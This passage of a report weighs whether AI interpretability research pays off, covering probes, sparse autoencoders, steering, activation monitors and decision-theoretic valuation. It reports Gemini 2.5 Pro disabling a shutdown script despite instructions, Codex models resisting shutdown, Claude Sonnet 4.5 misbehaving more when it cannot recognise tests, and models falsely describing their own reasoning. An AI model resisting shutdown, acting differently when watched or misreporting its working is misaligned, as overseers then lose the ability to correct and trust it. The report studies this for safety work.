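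One of his cases comes from the study of knots. Researchers trained a network on measurements of a knot's geometry to predict its signature, a number that comes from the knot's algebraic description. The network did much better than chance, which suggested an undiscovered connection between the geometry and the signature. The researchers used an attribution method to find the measurements that mattered most to the prediction, and mathematicians turned these into a conjecture. The first version was false, but the mathematicians proved a corrected one. The attribution method used the network's internals only to rank its inputs. Nobody had to work out the network's algorithm, and the final theorem does not involve a network.

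On Duede's argument, scientists who confirm what a model suggests avoid believing something false because the model suggested it, but they may still not understand what they have confirmed. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) want teams of AI agents to propose and test scientific models, but in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* they worry that researchers will generate papers without understanding them.

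In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that a model's complexity usually limits the understanding we can gain from it much less than *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent. She compares two opaque neural networks that classify images. One recognises skin cancer, and it can contribute to understanding because doctors have a great deal of independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to the disease. The other was said to detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Its predictions could reflect grooming or the way people pose, so they do little to support a biological explanation.

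In *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022), Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept Sullivan's claim for a weak kind of understanding, but argue that explaining a phenomenon with a model requires a better grasp of the model itself. The skin cancer case seems to support both sides. Doctors can learn from the classifier that photographs contain enough information for a diagnosis. To learn which visual signs distinguish a dangerous mole, they need to know what the classifier responds to. If interpretability research shows that it responds to a sign nobody has studied, they will still need new evidence to link that sign to the disease.

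### Teaching through conversation

A language model could help with this by answering questions. Kim and colleagues use the term *agentic interpretability* for methods in which a model actively helps a person understand it over several turns of conversation. The model builds a picture of what the person knows and uses it to decide what to explain, while the person forms a better picture of the model. For example, a mathematician reading the invariant subspace proof might understand nilpotent operators but not why the limit has no invariant subspaces. A good tutor would notice this and explain the limit.

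The approach depends on the model being cooperative. Kim and colleagues concede that a conversation may miss important behaviours, especially if the model is deceptive, so they think methods that inspect internals may be better for high-stakes safety work. Circuit analysis aims for an exhaustive and precise account, which is harder to get from inputs and outputs alone. Conversations are also hard to evaluate because each person's replies change the explanation, so two people may come away with different ones. Kim and colleagues suggest ending the conversation with a written summary that others can check.

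A deceptive or mistaken tutor matters less when the student can check what it says. A student can find a mistake in Claude's explanation of its counterexample by returning to the proof, but has no such way to check Claude's account of how it found the counterexample, and models sometimes give false accounts of their own working. Kim and colleagues propose combining the two approaches by questioning a model while researchers alter its activations, much as surgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. A false explanation would then have to stay consistent with what the researchers could see and change.

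### Predictions without a derivation

Most scientific predictions cannot be checked the way a proof can. If a model predicts that a patient has a 20% chance of a stroke within a year, neither a stroke nor a year without one shows that the estimate was right. Doctors can measure the model's accuracy by comparing many such predictions with what happened, but this does not reveal the reasons for the predictions. A protein model that outputs only amino acids or structures cannot provide those reasons in words. A language model could suggest reasons for the protein model's predictions, but these would be hypotheses, not a report of what the protein model computed.

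Researchers can often learn from such a model by changing its inputs if they know what to change. Examining its internals is most useful when they don't, as in the Alzheimer's study, where features pointed to the length of DNA fragments rather than methylation.

Looking inside a model could also save experiments. Suppose a model recommends 1,000 molecules as possible drugs, of which 100 work, and a laboratory can test only 50. If it chose them at random, it would find about five that work. Now suppose researchers find from the model's features that 500 of the recommendations rest on an error in the training data, and suppose none of those 500 molecules works. All 100 working molecules are then among the other 500, so testing 50 of those would find about ten.

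If the researchers misread the features and discarded the wrong molecules, they would find fewer drugs, but the experiments would still stop them from calling a useless molecule effective. Duede's argument therefore applies to interpretability too, because a partly wrong explanation can still lead to a discovery if someone tests the idea independently. An auditor who asks whether a model deceived its users is less protected from such a mistake, because her conclusion is about the model's own computation.

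## Whether the research has paid off in practice

Simpler methods compete with interpretability on several of the tasks reported so far. geNomad finds viral DNA better than Evo 2's prophage feature does, and prompting beats steering on most benchmarks. Some critics think this is true of the whole field, and that explanations based on a model's internals may be interesting, and even correct, but other methods are more useful for practical work.

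To test this objection, we define a *practical benefit* as an improvement over the best method that does not use a model's internals, given equal resources, on a task that someone outside the field cares about. Each condition rules out a way of making a method look better than it is. If researchers compare interpretability methods only with one another, the best one may be worse than a well-written prompt. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* calls this "grading on a curve". If researchers ignore the resources used, they favour methods that need months of expert work. They can also always invent a task that suits their tool, such as making a chatbot talk about the Golden Gate Bridge.

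The hiring study comes close to meeting this standard. Employers care about bias, and changing the model's activations reduced it where instructions had failed. An employer could instead delete names from CVs, but that would miss subtler clues such as membership of an alumni group. The triage experiment did not meet the standard because steering left most of the missed hazards uncorrected.

### Recognising harmful requests

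In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing sparse autoencoders on recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They expected the autoencoders to do well on unfamiliar requests. An ordinary probe uses every number in an activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples in its training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features seemed less likely to do so.

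The researchers used activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and checked them on 1,014 similar ones. They added *jailbreaks* to some harmful prompts. These are tricks for getting a model to comply, such as asking it to play a character in a television show. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. Another 3,850 prompts came from different sources and used different jailbreaks and harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

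The ordinary probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. The autoencoder's best single feature could not separate the training prompts. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. The autoencoder also seemed to lose relevant information. An ordinary probe trained on its reconstructions of the activations scored about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on new ones.

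The autoencoder was useful for checking the data. One of the best features for separating the two groups of examples responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers used this finding to correct the data before the final comparison, which helped the competing method.

Other studies reached similar conclusions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could also detect such flaws in data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong method to compare them with. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

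These results are stronger evidence against sparse autoencoders than against using models' internals, because the probe that performed best also uses activations. To find out whether the probe has a practical benefit, researchers would have to compare it with a classifier given only the text, such as a small language model asked to judge each request. The probe's main advantage would probably be that it needs less compute.

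### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give sparse autoencoders less priority. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported that Neel Nanda's team had gone further and stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks, turning instead to *pragmatic interpretability*. In this approach, researchers start from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, such as models behaving differently when they are being tested. They then choose a *proxy task*, a measurable task on current models that would show progress on that problem. They try the simplest methods first, including ones that do not use the model's internals.

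The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much a better score would help people who wanted to use the tool.

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the post's main example of the new approach. The model's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests rose from 0% to about 8% when researchers steered it away from recognising them as tests. They derived the steering direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. This is a strong case for a practical benefit, because Anthropic needed the answer before releasing the model. More realistic tests are the obvious alternative, but they are difficult to write when models can recognise text written by other models. Nanda's team could not think of a method it expected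 to work better than steering.

In another case, researchers did not need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that the computer would shut it down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority over the problems, it always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown despite this instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

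### Are neural networks too complex to explain?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that complete reverse-engineering was never realistic. They base this on the nature of complex systems and on the field's record.

Critics of mechanistic interpretability point out that scientists rarely explain complex systems from the smallest parts upwards. Meteorologists do not track every molecule of air, and psychologists do not add up the contributions of single neurons. This is a good argument for studying larger parts of a system, but explanations at that scale can still be mechanistic. Weather forecasters, for example, calculate how pressure, temperature and wind in one block of air affect the next. Interpretability researchers can likewise study directions or groups of neurons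 when single neurons are too detailed.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that people cannot explain many of their own decisions, such as why they chose one parking space over the next. They think it ambitious to expect a step-by-step account from a similarly complex AI system. But a driver has no record of what her brain did, whereas researchers could trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers, even though the model's own explanation of its method was wrong.

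They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind probably could not capture what an advanced model does. The model's weights fill terabytes, whereas a person can keep in mind perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph were enough, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A terabyte is a billion kilobytes, so this seems right about complete explanations, but it does not rule out a short explanation of one behaviour. For example, a single direction has a large effect on whether a model refuses a request.

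A short explanation leaves out unusual cases, which Hendrycks and Hiscott think are often the dangerous ones. This is a serious problem for an auditor looking for deception, but behavioural tests can miss unusual cases too, and so can *representation engineering*, the method that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. It involves looking for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthening or suppressing them, which this report calls probing and steering. Hendrycks helped to develop the method, and he and Hiscott credit it with making models more honest and harder to attack. Their essay is therefore better evidence against explaining models neuron by neuron than against studying their internals.

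The essay concludes that the returns on more than a decade of work in the field have been "roughly nonexistent". In one example, a neuron in BERT seemed to respond to a particular kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried another dataset. In another, a DeepMind team took months to find the parts of a 70-billion-weight model involved in one task, and those parts did less well when the task's format changed slightly.

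These failures are real, but judging whether the research has paid off also requires counting its successes and costs. The essay leaves out some of the successes because it treats representation engineering as a rival. It also appeared before the Sonnet 4.5 audit and Cammarata's essay. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi considers Cammarata's essay an important advance, but not a sign that researchers will soon solve interpretability. In May 2025 it was reasonable to say that the most heavily promoted methods had disappointed, but too strong to say that the whole field had produced almost nothing useful. That broader claim has since become harder to defend.

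### From findings to decisions

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* blames the research's limited practical impact largely on how the field judges its work. The paper defines a finding as *actionable* if it leads people to make a decision outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

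Actionability has two dimensions. *Concreteness* is how precisely researchers specify the action. "This could help with safety" is vague, whereas "remove this direction at layer 20" is concrete, even if nobody has tried it. *Validation* is how well tests show that the action does some good. The paper rates the AlphaZero study with four grandmasters highly on both, which seems generous for a study without a control group.

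The paper expects interpretability to be particularly useful in five domains.

- Some faults, such as bias and false statements, persist as models grow, so developers need to know what causes them.
- Alignment concerns what a model is trying to achieve, which its behaviour may not reveal.
- Targeted repairs could correct one behaviour without the expense and side effects of retraining.
- Designers of new architectures could rely less on trial and error.
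- Translating technical findings into familiar concepts could tell a radiologist whether a diagnosis depended on something clinically relevant.

The evidence differs between domains. The hiring study supports the first and third. For architecture, the paper cites *induction heads*, parts of a language model that help it continue patterns from earlier in a text. Their discovery influenced the design of Mamba, a different kind of network. On alignment, the paper argues that nobody can fully establish what a model is trying to do without interpretability. Even if that is true, it shows only that people need interpretability tools, and current ones might not be good enough.

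Researchers can know that a finding affects decisions without knowing how much it is worth. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman thinks they should use decision theory to work this out. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman explains that they have to specify the possible facts, the available actions, what the decision-maker can see, and a score for each combination of action and fact. They also need to know how often each combination of facts and information occurs. The value of an explanation is then how much it improves the average score.

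Suppose an auditor has to flag or pass each of 100 models, 20 of which were trained on toxic text. She can read the models' outputs, and some of them look suspicious.

| What the model writes | Models | Trained on toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Looks suspicious | 30 | 18 |
| Looks normal | 70 | 2 |

Suppose the auditor gets one point for each correct decision. If she ignores what the models write, her best policy is to pass them all, which scores 80. If she makes the best use of their writing, she flags the 30 suspicious models and passes the rest. She is then right about 18 of the flagged models and 68 of the others, for a score of 86. Now suppose that real auditors score 82 unaided and 84 when they also see an explanation of each model. The explanation adds 2 points, which is half the gap between their unaided score and 86.

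The score should also reflect how serious each mistake is. If passing a toxic model loses 5 points and flagging a harmless one loses 1, an auditor who ignores the writing should flag everything, losing 80 points. One who uses it well flags 12 harmless models and misses 2 toxic ones, losing 12 + 10 = 22. The writing is now worth 58 points instead of 6. A tool that barely improves average accuracy could therefore be very valuable where some mistakes are much worse than others. Hullman adds that researchers often give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then judge them by another, which makes the results impossible to interpret.

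Hullman also argues that an explanation cannot raise the ceiling, here 86, because it only helps people extract information already implicit in the model's inputs and outputs. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a version of this for a perfect reasoner who has all the information the model was given. The proof applies when everyone is using one known model, so it does not seem to fit the auditor, who is trying to find out how each model differs from the others. Two models can produce the same outputs and still differ internally, so their activations can give her new information. If the activations let her tell the 18 toxic models in the suspicious group from the 12 harmless ones, she could score 98.

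People may not make better decisions with such information. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions. About half of the studies gave people explanations, which did not significantly improve their decisions. The studies were not specifically about mechanistic explanations, but they are a good reason to test explanations on the people meant to use them.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

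Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these work together. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this was no longer the team's main focus and that a complete account had proved difficult. The team now focuses on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model does not mention in writing and finding its cause.

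Translating activations into text has been easier, and Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

The change is partly because black-box monitoring may be getting worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A practical benefit is defined as an improvement over the best method that does not use internals. If that method gets worse, tools that read activations offer a larger benefit even if they do not improve.

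Anthropic's use of these monitors shows that it considers them worth running, but not how much they add. To measure that, someone would have to run an activation monitor and a transcript monitor on the same conversations, at the same cost and with the same number of false alarms, and count the real incidents each caught. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three other approaches, all based on behaviour: running fixed tests, observing models during training and in production, and having AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that models increasingly recognise tests, a problem that steering helped Anthropic with.

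Barez and colleagues wrote their survey to answer the question "Does understanding how models work actually make them safer?" They hold that behavioural safety measures are not robust to sophisticated failures such as deception, but they consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with such failures either. They treat interpretability as one method among many, to be used together with behavioural tests. The Sonnet 4.5 audit supports combining them, because the behavioural test had stopped being informative on its own and steering would have shown little without a test that counted misbehaviour.

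### Research with no immediate use

Some researchers object to judging interpretability by practical tasks at all. Bau argues that nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful, so researchers should follow their curiosity. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin, before developing their theories, trying to predict how those theories would change the world and considering only plans that would bring benefits within ten years. Researchers who have to show results quickly may avoid the questions that lead to deep theories.

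In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh thinks the danger is greatest when researchers try to serve both aims. Studying a model's internals takes extra effort, but the results are compared with those of black-box methods, which don't require it. Projects then continue if they improve a measured score, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, which may help an auditor but cannot show which part of an activation led to the description it produces.

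There is some evidence that interpretability research can be valuable without an immediate practical use. In 2021, researchers described certain layers of language models as a kind of memory from which the model retrieves information. They proposed no use for the idea, but other teams later built on it to edit facts in models. The work on modular addition also had no practical benefit, but it gave one of the clearest accounts of how a network learns.

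But the examples of Newton and Darwin leave out the curious people whose ideas led nowhere. Nanda's team accepts that part of the field should do undirected research, but recommends setting a time limit, often two weeks, and then looking for a prediction that could test the idea. The prediction doesn't have to concern a useful product. For example, it could be that removing the refusal direction will stop a model from refusing.

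This suggests that every explanation should be falsifiable, even a purely scientific one, but that work should also have to beat the alternatives only if researchers promise a practical benefit. A two-week limit may be too short for some questions, and the team allows more time when experiments take longer.

### False confidence and opportunity cost

A tool that works some of the time can still do harm. Suppose a company's reviewers catch 90 of every 100 serious incidents, and a new monitor catches half of those they miss. Together they should catch 95. But if the reviewers trust the monitor and check less carefully, they might catch only 70. The monitor would then catch 15 of the other 30, bringing the total to 85, fewer than the reviewers caught before. A company can guard against this by keeping its existing checks and measuring how many incidents the whole system catches. Lindsey's warning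 about the primary line of defence is useful for the same reason.

Researchers can also mislead themselves. Kantamneni and colleagues wanted the autoencoders to outperform other methods, and they nearly fooled themselves before they tried stronger baselines. A company that wants to release a model has an even stronger motive to accept a reassuring explanation, which is a good reason to let outsiders choose the baselines.

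Spending time and money on interpretability also leaves less for other safety work, such as building realistic tests. Hendrycks and Hiscott would reduce the field's funding, while Amodei hopes that interpretability can succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful. How much other work the research displaces depends on the method. Probes are inexpensive enough that even a small benefit can justify one, but training sparse autoencoders on a large model costs far more, and Smith and colleagues suspected in 2025 that the field had invested too much in them. Moving researchers to other problems may be relatively easy, since Nanda's team found that skills such as forming hypotheses and designing careful experiments were just as useful for studying how models behave.
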